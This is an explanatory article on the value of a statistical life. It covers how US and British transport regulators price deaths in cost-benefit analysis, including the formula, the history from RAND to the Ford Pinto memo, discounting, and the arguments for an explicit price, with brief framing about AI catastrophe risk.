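# The value of a statistical life: how transport regulators price deaths, and whether the method fits AI risk

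## What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of dying that add up to one expected death prevented. Governments use it to put a monetary value on the deaths a safety measure would prevent, so that they can compare that value with the measure's cost and decide whether the measure is worthwhile. Economists call this comparison cost-benefit analysis.

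The US Department of Transportation (DOT) currently sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which count costs and benefits in 2025 dollars. The figure comes from the version of DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect in March 2026.

Most of the hazards DOT prices are familiar. Car crashes happen every day, each kills few people, and the police record them. An AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused or enabled by AI that kills very many people and perhaps everyone, has no past cases to count. Whether a regulator could price that risk in the same way depends a good deal on what the VSL measures.

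### The basic case

If each of a town's 100,000 residents has a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year from the same hazard, the town can expect one death from it (100,000 × 1/100,000). If each resident would pay up to $142 to remove the hazard, together they would pay up to $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL), and it equals one resident's $142 divided by her 1-in-100,000 risk.

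Each resident of the town gives up $142 to remove a risk she would probably never have noticed. Economists call this amount her willingness to pay. No resident pays $14.2 million or names a sum for which she would agree to die. Economists infer willingness to pay from surveys or from the extra pay that riskier jobs carry, and they argue about both methods.

An expected death is also an average, not a forecast. If the residents' risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that the hazard would have killed nobody this year, a 37% chance that it would have killed one person, and a 26% chance that it would have killed two or more. The town may well pay for the measure and save no one, but across many such towns the measure would save an average of about one life per town.

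DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* uses a similar example, in which a person who would pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 has a VSL of $10 million. DOT assumes that her payment rises in proportion to the risk reduction, so she would pay $2,000 for a cut of 2 in 10,000 and $5,000 for a cut of 5 in 10,000.

### Why it is not what a person is worth

DOT acknowledges that the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) is easily misunderstood. Its guidance keeps the term but insists that the subject is "not the valuation of life as such, but the valuation of reductions in risks." *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a protocol for World Health Organization member states, estimates VSLs from national income per head. Its global average for 2024 is 3.76 million international dollars, a unit that corrects for differences in price levels.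 DOT's figure for the same year is $13.7 million. The gap mostly reflects the fact that people with more money can give up more of it for safety, not a judgment that American lives are worth more. Some critics find the link to income troubling in itself.

Unlike the VSL, court awards for wrongful death usually compensate the survivors for a financial loss. According to *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, the appropriate measure for that purpose is the present value of lost earnings plus medical costs. That sum leaves out the loss to the person who died. The human capital method, which regulators used before the VSL, left it out too, because it valued a death by the earnings lost. Under that method, a retired person with no earnings would count for almost nothing, though she may care as much as anyone about staying alive.

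### The formula

The theory behind the $142 is a short piece of algebra. The economists Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give the standard version, which goes back to work by Jacques Drèze in 1962. Take a person with wealth w who has a probability p of dying in the coming year. Let u(w) stand for her utility, meaning how well off she is by her own lights, if she has wealth w and lives. Let v(w) stand for the utility of the same wealth if she dies, which is above zero if she cares what her heirs receive. Her expected utility weights the two by their probabilities:

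V = (1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w)

Now offer her a slightly lower risk at a price. A small cut in risk, Δp, raises her expected utility by Δp × [u(w) − v(w)]. Paying a small sum, Δw, lowers it by Δw × [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)], where u′(w) and v′(w) are the extra utility that one more dollar brings her if she lives and if she dies. The most she would pay is the sum at which the gain and the loss cancel out. Setting them equal and dividing gives:

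VSL = Δw/Δp = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)]

The top line is what she stands to lose by dying. The bottom line is what a dollar is worth to her on average, before she knows whether she will live. The VSL is therefore a rate of exchange, the rate at which she trades wealth for survival probability. (Hammitt and Treich let p stand for the chance of surviving, so p and 1 − p change places in their version.)

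If a dollar is worth more to a living person than to her estate, the formula implies that VSL rises with both wealth and danger. A richer person has more to lose and misses each dollar less. A person in greater danger is less likely to live to spend the money she keeps. Economists call the effect of danger on VSL the "dead-anyway effect".

The VSL varies from person to person, and over time for the same person. DOT deliberately ignores this variation and uses one national value each year, whatever the age or income of the people at risk. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for regulatory analysis in its Circular A-4, also opposes varying the value by age. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, OMB suggests that agencies consider a second estimate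 based on the value of a statistical life year (VSLY), which prices one expected year of life instead of one death.

The formula holds only for marginal changes in risk, which hardly affect a person's wealth or chance of survival. At a VSL of $14.2 million, it implies that a person would pay $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk of death, which is more than most people have. DOT says that a constant VSL is not appropriate for much larger risks.

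### Statistical and identified deaths

The $142 also depends on nobody knowing whom the hazard will kill. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose 1968 essay began the modern literature, wrote that his subject was "not a particular death, but a statistical death." A statistical death is one expected from the probabilities, before anyone knows who will die. Societies seem to spend far more freely to save an identified person, such as a miner trapped underground, than to prevent a statistical death, and economists have long argued about whether they should.

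Hammitt and Treich treat the difference between statistical and identified lives as one of information. At one end, everybody faces the same small risk, as far as anyone can tell. At the other, people know that one of them bears nearly all of it. John Broome had presented this contrast as a paradox in 1978. In his example, a building project will probably kill one worker out of a large group. If nobody knows which one, each worker might accept a modest sum for his small share of the risk, and the project might pass a cost-benefit test. If the victim is known beforehand, he may refuse any sum, and the project then fails by an infinite margin, even though one worker dies in either case.

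The paradox also arises in less extreme cases. Hammitt and Treich show it with two people, and I use invented numbers to illustrate their example. Each person owns $100,000, would otherwise be certain to survive, values every dollar equally while alive and has no use for money after death. A project exposes them to an average risk of 1 in 10. If they know only that, each needs $11,111 to accept it, since a 90% chance of having $111,111 is worth a certain $100,000. Then they learn that one of them bears a 2-in-10 risk and the other none. The first now needs $25,000 and the second needs nothing, so the average is $12,500. A project that pays $12,000 per person would therefore pass before they learn who bears the risk but fail afterward, although expected deaths are 0.2 in both cases.

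The same reasoning mostly doesn't explain the case of the miner. If people start from the same risk and a measure will cut it more for some than for others, telling them who gains most lowers the total they are willing to pay, because a person's willingness to pay rises less than in proportion to the size of the cut. Hammitt and Treich conclude that cost-benefit analysis has no built-in preference for identified victims, and they suggest empathy, legal responsibility, lobbying and politicians' appeals to voters to explain why such victims are favored.

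The difficulty is mild for a transport regulator, because nobody knows in advance which drivers will die, and most safety rules spread a tiny change in risk over millions of drivers.

### How a regulator uses the figure

DOT prepares an economic analysis for every rule it proposes or makes final, and its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists the VSL among the values used in some of these analyses. As an example, suppose DOT is considering requiring a new part in 15 million vehicles, and its engineers expect the part to prevent 50 deaths.

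If the part costs $40 a car, the rule costs $600 million, or $12 million per death prevented, and it passes because that is below the $14.2 million VSL. If the part costs $60 a car, the rule costs $900 million, or $18 million per death prevented, and it fails if only deaths are counted. The 50 people then die in crashes they would have survived with the part. These are accepted deaths, which a regulator could prevent but doesn't because prevention costs more than the VSL. Counting only deaths, the rule breaks even at about $47 a car.

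DOT does not want its officials to apply the line so mechanically. It wrote in its 2016 guidance that the official values "do not establish a threshold dividing justifiable from unjustifiable actions" and only mark out a region where officials can be more or less confident that a rule does net good. The guidance calls figures like the $12 million and the $18 million "break-even" VSLs, the values an official would have to assume for a rule's benefits to equal its costs.

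Crashes injure many more people than they kill, so a real analysis would not stop at deaths. Economists lack good estimates of what people would pay to avoid each kind of injury. DOT instead rates injuries by how much quality of life they take away and for how long, and turns the ratings into fractions of the VSL:

| Severity of injury | Fraction of the VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
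| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

Counting injuries as fractions of a death can make a failing rule pass. Suppose the $60 part also prevents 150 serious injuries. At 0.105 each, they count as 15.75 deaths, which brings the total to 65.75. The cost per equivalent death drops from $18 million to $13.7 million, and the rule passes. The federal truck-safety agency also uses each year's new VSL to update its estimates of what truck and bus crashes cost, as FMCSA's *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026) describes.

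Because the VSL is uncertain, DOT has analysts repeat their calculations with a low and a high value. The 2016 guidance set these at $5.4 million and $13.4 million, around a central value of $9.6 million. Scaled in proportion to today's central value, they would be roughly $8 million and $20 million, though this is my own calculation and not an official range.

At the low value the $40 part fails, and at the high value the $60 part passes even without counting the injuries, so both verdicts depend on the choice of VSL. A rule that cost $2 million per death prevented would pass at every value in the range, and one that cost $50 million would fail at every value. DOT warns analysts not to attach probabilities to the low and high figures, because it has no reliable way to estimate how likely either is to be right.

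### Discounting

The car-part calculations so far treat all the costs and saved lives as if they fell in one year. In practice the cost comes first and the deaths prevented are spread over the life of the vehicles. Analysts therefore discount later benefits and costs, reducing them to what they are worth today. They divide a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. The usual reason for discounting is that money not spent now could earn a return in the meantime.

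Suppose the part prevents five deaths a year for ten years, starting a year after carmakers fit it. The benefit is $71 million a year, which totals $710 million over ten years without discounting, $606 million at a discount rate of 3%, and $499 million at 7%. Fitting the $40 part costs $600 million in total, so the benefits slightly exceed the cost at 3% and fall well short of it at 7%.

DOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides for grant applicants, uses the example of a railway crossing where seven people died in ten years. A $50 million project would separate the road from the track and, by assumption, prevent all such deaths. At the 2024 VSL of $13.7 million, the lives saved are valued at $9.59 million a year. DOT discounts to 2024 at 7% a year, so a death prevented in 2037 counts for about $5.7 million. Including small savings in travel time, discounted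 benefits over ten years total $57.3 million, against discounted costs of $40.8 million. Without discounting, the benefits would be about twice the costs.

The choice of discount rate is partly political. OMB's 2003 Circular A-4 had agencies use both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced these with a single 2% rate in 2023, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data. OMB rescinded the 2023 circular in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

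Over a car's lifetime, the discount rate decides the result only when costs and benefits are close. Over centuries, it can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In a 2002 article that the economist Viscusi quotes, Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling noted that at 5%, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now matter less than one death today. Their arithmetic is right, because 500 years at 5% divides the weight of a future death by about 39 billion. At 2% the divisor is only about 20,000, so the same billion deaths would weigh as much as 50,000 today.

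## How transport regulators came to put a price on deaths

The modern method of pricing deaths began in US military planning and was later applied to roads. In 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a think tank it funded, to design a first strike on the Soviets. RAND did not account for the lives of the aircrew in its proposal. This angered the Air Force and led economists to study what a life is worth, according to Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*.

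### RAND's bombers

Edwin Paxson, who led the study, wanted to find the mix of bombers and bombs that would do the most damage with a fixed budget and stock of fissile material. His team used a computer to compare more than 400,000 combinations. In 1950 they recommended sending large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys with no nuclear weapon on board. They expected the Soviets to shoot down many of the planes but thought enough would get through.

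The plan looked efficient partly because Paxson's team gave the crews' lives a weight of zero. They saw no way to put a number on those lives. One alternative version of the model minimized the lives lost per unit of damage, but no version traded lives against dollars.

Many Air Force commanders were former pilots, and they were furious. They also wanted the newer turbojets and objected to some of RAND's assumptions. RAND had assumed that the bombers would fly only from North America, although the actual plans used forward bases, and that the US would get only one strike, so a crew that came home had no further use in the model.

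RAND rushed out a more modest study, and its economists turned to the missing price of an airman's life. Jack Hirshleifer wrote in a 1950 memo that training a replacement might cost $10,000, but that the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 of equipment if that saved the man. He argued that planners should value the man at the most the Air Force would give up to save him, "cold-blooded as it may sound." In 1951 Hirshleifer and five colleagues added that generals reveal such an exchange rate between money and lives whenever they choose between a cheap plan and a safer one.

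Other RAND economists thought it was a mistake to look for a single number. Charles Hitch and Roland McKean argued in 1960 that no existing measure gave a generally valid value of human life. They preferred to show the generals the cheapest option at each level of casualties and let them choose.

### Carlson's pilots

Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, took up Hirshleifer's approach in a 1963 Harvard dissertation, with Schelling as one of his supervisors. He looked for decisions in which the Air Force had already traded money for lives.

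He found one in the emergency procedures for pilots who lost the artificial "feel" in their flight controls. The manual specified when to eject and when to try to land. Ejecting more often saves pilots but destroys aircraft, so the Air Force was in effect trading planes for pilots' lives. Carlson calculated that the Air Force must value a life at $270,000 or more, which he thought the cost of training a pilot easily justified.

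His other case was an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber. The Air Force first estimated that the design would cost $80 million. Carlson allowed for overruns and upkeep, assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and calculated a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9.0 million per life. The two results don't contradict each other, because each is only a lower bound. Carlson also suspected that the generals' sympathy for fellow pilots and their wish to show crews that they mattered had pushed the figure up.

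Carlson came close to the modern VSL in a passage on hazard pay. A pilot accepted an extra yearly risk of death between 0.00232 and 0.00464 for about $2,280. Banzhaf divides the money by the risk and gets between $491,000 and $983,000 per expected death. (He calls the risks percentage points, but the division works only if they are probabilities.) Carlson never did the division because he considered lives only in the government's choices and risks only in the pilot's, and had no reason to convert one into the other.

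### Schelling's change of question

Schelling joined the two in 1968, in an essay called "The Life You Save May Be Your Own." He had spent a year at RAND in 1958–59 as Hitch's guest, while Hitch was still using bomber crews as his standard example. Hirshleifer and Carlson had asked what a life was worth to the Air Force, but Schelling asked what a lower risk was worth "to the people who may die," and proposed that governments use that value for public projects.

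The economist Gary Fromm had suggested a similar calculation in 1965, dividing what a person would pay for a lower risk by the size of the reduction. He interpreted the result as the value of a human life, whereas Schelling interpreted it as the value of many small reductions in risk added together. Fromm and one other economist published comments alongside Schelling's essay, and both were dismissive.

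Banzhaf thinks the phrase "statistical life" did much to persuade people. Officials counted a project's benefits in lives, so they needed a value for lives, but economists could measure only what people would pay to reduce risks. The new term could be used for both, and it sounded familiar because engineers already used "statistical life" for the expected lifespan of a product such as a light bulb. Schelling suggested that economists could find the values in market prices or surveys, and by 1976 others had published work using each.

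### Britain: from lost output to willingness to pay

British road-accident costing relied for decades on the human capital method, the alternative to Schelling's approach. In "The Cost of Road Accidents", published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1956, D.J. Reynolds wrote that it was "beyond the competence of the economist" to put objective values on pain, fear and suffering. Schelling quoted the line and answered that the same would be true of cola and Novocain, the dental anesthetic, if nobody sold them and nobody asked people what they would pay.

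The human capital method has two versions. Gross output counts everything the victim would have earned, and net output subtracts what she would have consumed. Under net output, a pensioner's death counts as a gain to the country because she consumes without earning. British officials ended up using gross output, with an added allowance for grief and suffering.

In 1988 the Department of Transport switched to willingness to pay, drawing largely on stated-preference surveys. The value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the British term for the value of a statistical life, rose from somewhat under £300,000 to £500,000 in 1987 prices. Safety schemes that had cost too much under the old value could now be justified.

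The Department for Transport, its successor, has since raised the figure in line with national income per head. By the early 2020s it was a little above £2 million, including lost output and medical costs. That is roughly a fifth of the American VSL. Britain's lower incomes explain only part of the gap. Much of the rest arises because the British value is based on surveys and the American one mainly on wages.

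### The 1972 figure and Ford's memorandum

American road regulators also began with lost output. In April 1972, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, put the cost of a road death at $200,725 in *Societal costs of motor vehicle accidents, preliminary report*. About $173,000 of that was lost productivity, and only $10,000 was for the victim's pain and suffering. Production losses still headed the list of costs in the agency's revised estimates, *1975 Societal Costs of Motor Vehicle Accidents* (Faigin, 1976).

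The $200,725 became notorious through Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), a magazine investigation of the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The magazine reported that the car industry had pressed NHTSA to produce a price for a life so that it could argue that safety rules cost too much. It also published figures from a Ford memorandum, "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires." Ford's analysts had rounded the federal value to $200,000 and compared the benefits of a fuel-system change with its cost. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) gives the inputs:

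| Item | Quantity | Value or cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Total cost** (cars and light trucks) | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Ford's memo put the cost of the change at $137 million. The change failed by a wide margin and would have broken even only if each death counted for about $689,000. Carlson's hazard-pay figures, had he worked them out, would have been some above and some below that value, and every value he drew from the B-58 capsule was above it. The result depended on the price per death, based on lost output, that Ford took from its regulator. Consumer prices have risen roughly sevenfold since the early 1970s, so the same change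 would now cost about $1 billion. The 180 deaths alone would count for about $2.6 billion at $14.2 million each, and the change would pass easily.

The memo doesn't support the popular story that Ford worked out that paying for burned Pinto drivers was cheaper than fixing the car. Its heading refers to the "static rollover test" in a proposed federal standard, which concerned fuel leaking from overturned cars, while the Pinto was notorious for its weakness in rear-end collisions. The memo's 12.5 million vehicles were 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, and Ford was building only about half a million Pintos a year. Ford also put the Pinto into production in August 1970, before NHTSA published its value for a death in 1972.

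Ford wrote the memo to persuade regulators. According to Mother Jones, the company's director of automotive safety attached it to a letter to DOT. In a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case," the law professor Gary Schwartz found that the memo covered all American cars, used the regulators' own value for a life and did not estimate what Ford might pay in lawsuits. WardsAuto, a trade publication, later cited his work when it corrected its own account of exploding Pintos. Schwartz put the deaths from rear-end Pinto fires at 27, whereas Mother Jones had given a conservative estimate of 500 and said the number could be 900.

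Schwartz's evidence doesn't show that the Pinto was safe. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on the ethics of the case, reports the accident rates he used. Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars on the road, slightly below the 7.3 for small cars generally. A separate Ford analysis of fires after rear-end collisions put the Pinto's death rate about 22% above that of other small cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into that figure, partly because the comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine in the back rather than its fuel tank.

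Mother Jones also reported that in Ford's tests, the fuel tank ruptured in every unmodified Pinto struck at more than 25 miles an hour, and that a one-dollar plastic baffle prevented a rupture in one test. In 1978, after NHTSA moved toward ordering a recall, Ford agreed to fit a plastic shield and a longer filler pipe. The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles, including a Mercury with nearly the same design.

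The scandal made companies wary of writing down such calculations. Two weeks before the best-known Pinto lawsuit went to the jury, California's highest court had encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Schwartz believed that many still hesitated to do so, because jurors found it unconscionable to weigh money against lives.

### Executive orders and the quarrel of 1982

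Government agencies had less choice. In February 1981 President Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, which told agencies, as far as the law allowed, not to regulate unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. For each major rule, generally one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, an agency had to send a cost-benefit analysis to the Office of Management and Budget. Earlier presidents had asked for economic reviews of rules, but Reagan gave the White House much more control over them.

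President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866. The new test was softer, requiring only that benefits "justify" costs, but agencies still had to examine the costs and benefits of both proposed and final rules, and OMB kept its review. Such an analysis is of little use to an agency whose rules mainly prevent deaths unless it has a price for a death, and neither order set one.

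The gap soon caused a dispute. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, wanted employers to label dangerous chemicals and keep safety instructions on hand. OSHA thought the rule was worth its cost, but OMB disagreed. The dispute reached the vice president, according to Marketplace's radio report *How to value a life, statistically speaking*. Viscusi, whom the government brought in to settle it, recalled officials who "said that life is too sacred to value."

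The White House budget office wanted to stop the rule. Viscusi settled the dispute with the VSL, which he estimated from the extra wages that workers earn in riskier jobs. This put a higher price on each death than Ford had used to argue against a safety rule. At that price, the rule's benefits exceeded its costs, and it went ahead.

Agencies did not agree on a common value afterward. Even in the 2000s, OMB accepted values from $1 million to $10 million, the Food and Drug Administration tended to use $5 million or $6.5 million, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used values as high as $7 million. EPA also tried assigning a lower value to older people's lives because they had fewer years left. It backed down in 2003 after a public outcry over this "senior death discount" reached Congress.

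### The American transport figure since 1993

DOT first issued guidance for all its agencies in January 1993. It adopted willingness to pay and set the VSL at $2.5 million. The change reached highway engineers through a Federal Highway Administration advisory, *Motor Vehicle Accident Costs*, which described the most useful measure as an all-inclusive one based on willingness to pay.

| Year | DOT's VSL | Reason for the change |
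|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $2.5 million | First department-wide value |
| 2002 | $3.0 million | Inflation |
| 2008 | $5.8 million | New studies, and a better inflation index |
| 2009 | $6.0 million | Prices and incomes |
| 2011 | $6.2 million | Prices and incomes |
| 2012 | $9.1 million | New review of the evidence |
| 2025 | $14.2 million | Prices and incomes |

The first official value, $2.5 million, was based mainly on a survey by the economist Ted Miller, who arrived at $2.2 million in 1988 dollars after rejecting 18 of 65 studies as unsound and correcting 15 more. Viscusi reviewed essentially the same studies without corrections and found that most of their estimates fell between $3 million and $7 million, so the official value depended heavily on Miller's judgment about which studies to trust.

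By 2008 DOT officials considered their figure "seriously out of date," in the words of a memo that Trottenberg and Rivkin reissued in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2011). The old method of updating had kept the figure too low. It ignored rising incomes, and it used a price index for the whole economy, although consumer prices are closer to what people have in mind when they decide what to pay for safety.

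The new value of $5.8 million was the simple average of five published estimates, which in 2007 dollars were $2.6 million, $5.2 million, $6.1 million, $6.6 million and $8.5 million. Dropping the lowest estimate would have raised the average to $6.6 million, and dropping the highest would have lowered it to about $5.1 million. DOT told officials to recognize "the essentially subjective quality of VSL." It also kept a single value for everyone and so did not repeat EPA's experiment with a separate value for older people.

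Consumer prices rose by about 75% between 1988 and 2007, which would have taken Miller's $2.2 million to about $3.9 million. By this estimate, inflation accounts for roughly $0.9 million of the increase from $3.0 million to $5.8 million. Newer studies account for most of the other $1.9 million, and higher incomes for a small part. If only the deaths prevented were counted as benefits, a rule that cost $4 million per death prevented would have failed a cost-benefit test in 2007 and passed in 2008.

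For the years that followed, DOT used a formula:

new VSL = old VSL × (growth in consumer prices) × (growth in real wages)^0.55

Each growth term is the ratio of the new level to the old one. The exponent, 0.55, is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. By the 2011 update, prices had risen 5.2% since 2007 and real wages 1.5%, which raised the unrounded VSL from $5.80 million to $6.15 million, published as $6.2 million. That year DOT also told analysts to increase the VSL by 0.877% a year, so preventing a death 30 years later would count for about 30% more before discounting.

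The 2011 revision also changed the injury weights, which are fractions of the VSL. The weight for a moderate injury roughly tripled, from 0.0155 to 0.047, and the weight for a serious injury rose from 0.0575 to 0.105. The weight for a critical injury fell from 0.7625 to 0.593. Because the VSL had also risen, the value of preventing a serious injury went from about $170,000 in 2002 to about $650,000 in 2011.

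DOT's value of a statistical life rose by $2.9 million from 2011 to 2012, reaching $9.1 million. Rising prices explain only about $0.3 million of that increase. The rest came from the review of wage-risk studies that DOT completed in 2013.

DOT has made no such revision since. It attributes the whole rise from $9.1 million to $14.2 million to prices and real incomes. Consumer prices rose by about 40% over those years, which accounts for about $3.6 million of the $5.1 million increase. Income growth accounts for the rest, and it has a larger effect than it used to because the 2013 method raises the VSL in full proportion to real income. If DOT had adjusted its 1993 figure only for consumer prices, it would now value a prevented death at a little under $6 million.

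## The case for an explicit price

Schelling based his case for pricing small risks on people's own choices. Later defenders also argued that agencies price deaths whether or not they admit it, and that a visible price is easier to correct than a hidden one. Neither argument depends on Schelling's. The best known of these defenders are Viscusi and Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal rules.

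### People already trade money for risk

Economists in the 1950s and 1960s disagreed about whose values should count when a government spends money on safety. According to Banzhaf, some thought that only politicians could decide, because nobody would trade his own life for a dam or a highway. In *The life you save may be your own*, Schelling (1968) argued that people's own values should count, writing that "where life and death are concerned we are all consumers." He reasoned that a safety program changes each person's risk only a little, and people make trades involving risks that small all the time.

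People often accept a higher risk of death for money or time. Elephant keepers at the Philadelphia Zoo earned an extra $1,000 a year because elephants are the animals most dangerous to keepers. Some drivers skip the seat belt to save a few seconds, and used cars with poor safety records sell for less. Hardly anyone would give up everything beyond bare subsistence to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, but according to the textbook chapter *Valuing Life and Other Nonmonetary Benefits*, only someone who would do so could claim to value her life infinitely.

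If people have such a rate, the argument goes, the state should buy safety for them at that rate. The car part in the earlier example was worth about $47 to each owner. A rule that makes owners pay $60 for it takes money they would rather spend on something else, perhaps a different kind of safety. But if the part costs $40, a regulator who doesn't require it also ignores their wishes, because they would have bought it. The argument can therefore support more regulation as easily as less.

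Setting an explicit price does not mean leaving safety to the market. Nobody can buy cleaner air or a highway barrier just for herself, and few car buyers can tell a safe fuel tank from a dangerous one. Viscusi thinks private markets handle many risks badly, above all pollution, as Sunstein noted in his New Republic review of two of Viscusi's books.

### Every safety budget implies a price

An agency that refuses to price deaths still has to choose which measures to pay for. If it adopts a measure that costs $5 million per death prevented, it is treating the prevention of a death as worth at least $5 million, and if it rejects one that costs $1 million, it is treating it as worth less than that. Carlson, the former pilot, noticed in 1963 that the government built some dams even though construction would kill more people than flood control would save. The government had decided that the electricity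 and irrigated land were worth the extra deaths, without ever naming a price.

Sunstein complained that these unstated prices were inconsistent with one another. In his review, federal safety rules cost anywhere from $10,000 to more than $1 billion per life saved, a "crazy-quilt pattern" that left the country both overregulated and underregulated. Analysts were not much more consistent than agencies. Graham and Vaupel (1981) reviewed about 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programs. Twenty-four put a dollar value on a life, and 15 of those used lost earnings.

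Tammy Tengs and her colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure the variation, in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected published economic analyses of American measures that lower the chance of an early death, from vaccinations to airplane safety. Where they could, they converted the published figures to net cost per year of life saved. Of the 587 measures, some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances.

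Tengs then worked with John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, to find out what the same money could have bought. They kept the 185 measures for which they had national figures and asked experts what share of the target population each one reached. They estimated that the country was spending $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saving 592,000 years of life. They then reassigned the money on paper, starting with the measure that had the lowest cost per year of life and working up until the $21.4 billion ran out. The new list would have saved 1.23 million years of life and about 60,000 more lives a year.

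Tengs demonstrated the method on a smaller scale in a report for NCPA, the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. She took ten measures on which the country was spending $210 million a year and spent the same sum according to different rules:

| How the $210 million is spent | Years of life saved annually |
|---|---|
| As it was | 7,645 |
| Programs that save the most years of life first | 8,357 |
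| Programs with the lowest total cost first | 8,367 |
| Programs that reach the most people first | 8,999 |
| Programs with the lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

The last rule necessarily comes out best, because the comparison is based on years of life saved per dollar. The studies are useful for estimating the size of the gap. One of the ten measures, screening Black newborns for sickle cell anemia, cost $236 per year of life saved but reached only four-fifths of the babies. Another, a limit on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, cost $5.4 million per year of life saved and was fully in force. The implied prices of a year of life differ by a factor of about 23,000. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would give the children 192 more years of life. At the emissions limit's average cost per year of life, the people near the plants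 would lose about three days in total.

Graham called the 60,000 avoidable deaths "statistical murder," which overstated the evidence. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) checked which of the 185 measures the government had taken. Ninety were environmental, and EPA had put only 11 of those into force. Thirty-one were bans on asbestos products. EPA never imposed ten of these bans, and a court threw out the other 21. Tengs replied that she and Graham had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as wholly absent, since companies may do things that EPA never required. That leaves at least 59 environmental measures that they counted as at least partly in place without any rule requiring them. Heinzerling doubts that companies would spend such sums voluntarily, and she seems right. If they didn't, Tengs and Graham's estimate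 relied on reallocating money that nobody was spending.

The 60,000 figure is therefore unreliable, and it is not mainly about regulation. By Heinzerling's account, more than half of the gain came from medicine and only about 5% from toxin control. She also found that none of the nine toxin controls among the ten most expensive measures had ever taken effect, so the most absurd prices on the list are for measures that agencies declined to adopt.

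The evidence that spending is uneven holds up better. Tengs's report lists a benzene waste rule that EPA adopted, at $19 million per year of life saved, and a workplace standard for power plants that OSHA considered but did not adopt, at $59,000. Heinzerling also objects that the studies ignore every benefit except lives, which matters for environmental rules because they often protect more than human life. Those other benefits might explain part of the gap of more than 300 to 1, but they would have to explain a very large part of it for the pattern to look sensible.

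The consistency argument supports a single price but doesn't determine what the price should be. Tengs could rank her measures without valuing a life. An agency needs a value only to decide where to stop funding measures. The last measure funded in the reassigned budget cost about $600,000 per year of life. Tengs thought that a VSL of $5 million implied a ceiling of a few hundred thousand dollars, so spending $21.4 billion would have been too much even with the measures funded in the best order. With a ceiling of $100,000 per year of life, the country could have spent less than it did and still saved more years of life.

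Choice and consistency can also conflict. According to *Public Policy Toward Life Saving*, a theoretical paper, spending a health budget to save the most lives may not match what people are willing to pay for. Because of the dead-anyway effect, for instance, a program that followed willingness to pay could help a few people at high risk when the same money would have saved more people at low risk. DOT's single national value is a compromise between the two, because it is based on what people will pay but is the same for everyone.

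### A published figure can be attacked and raised

Protesters could object to EPA's lower value for older people in 2003 because the agency had written it down. DOT officials could see in 2008 that $3.0 million was out of date, and they nearly doubled it. An explicit number is easier to criticize, even for people who find any price on life demeaning.

Viscusi argues that a death without a price tends to count for less. He began his career by criticizing federal studies of dams and other water projects, which favored construction partly because they left out ecological damage that was hard to price. He drew the same lesson from the 1982 dispute over chemical labels, in which OSHA nearly lost its rule because it had counted only lost earnings and medical costs.

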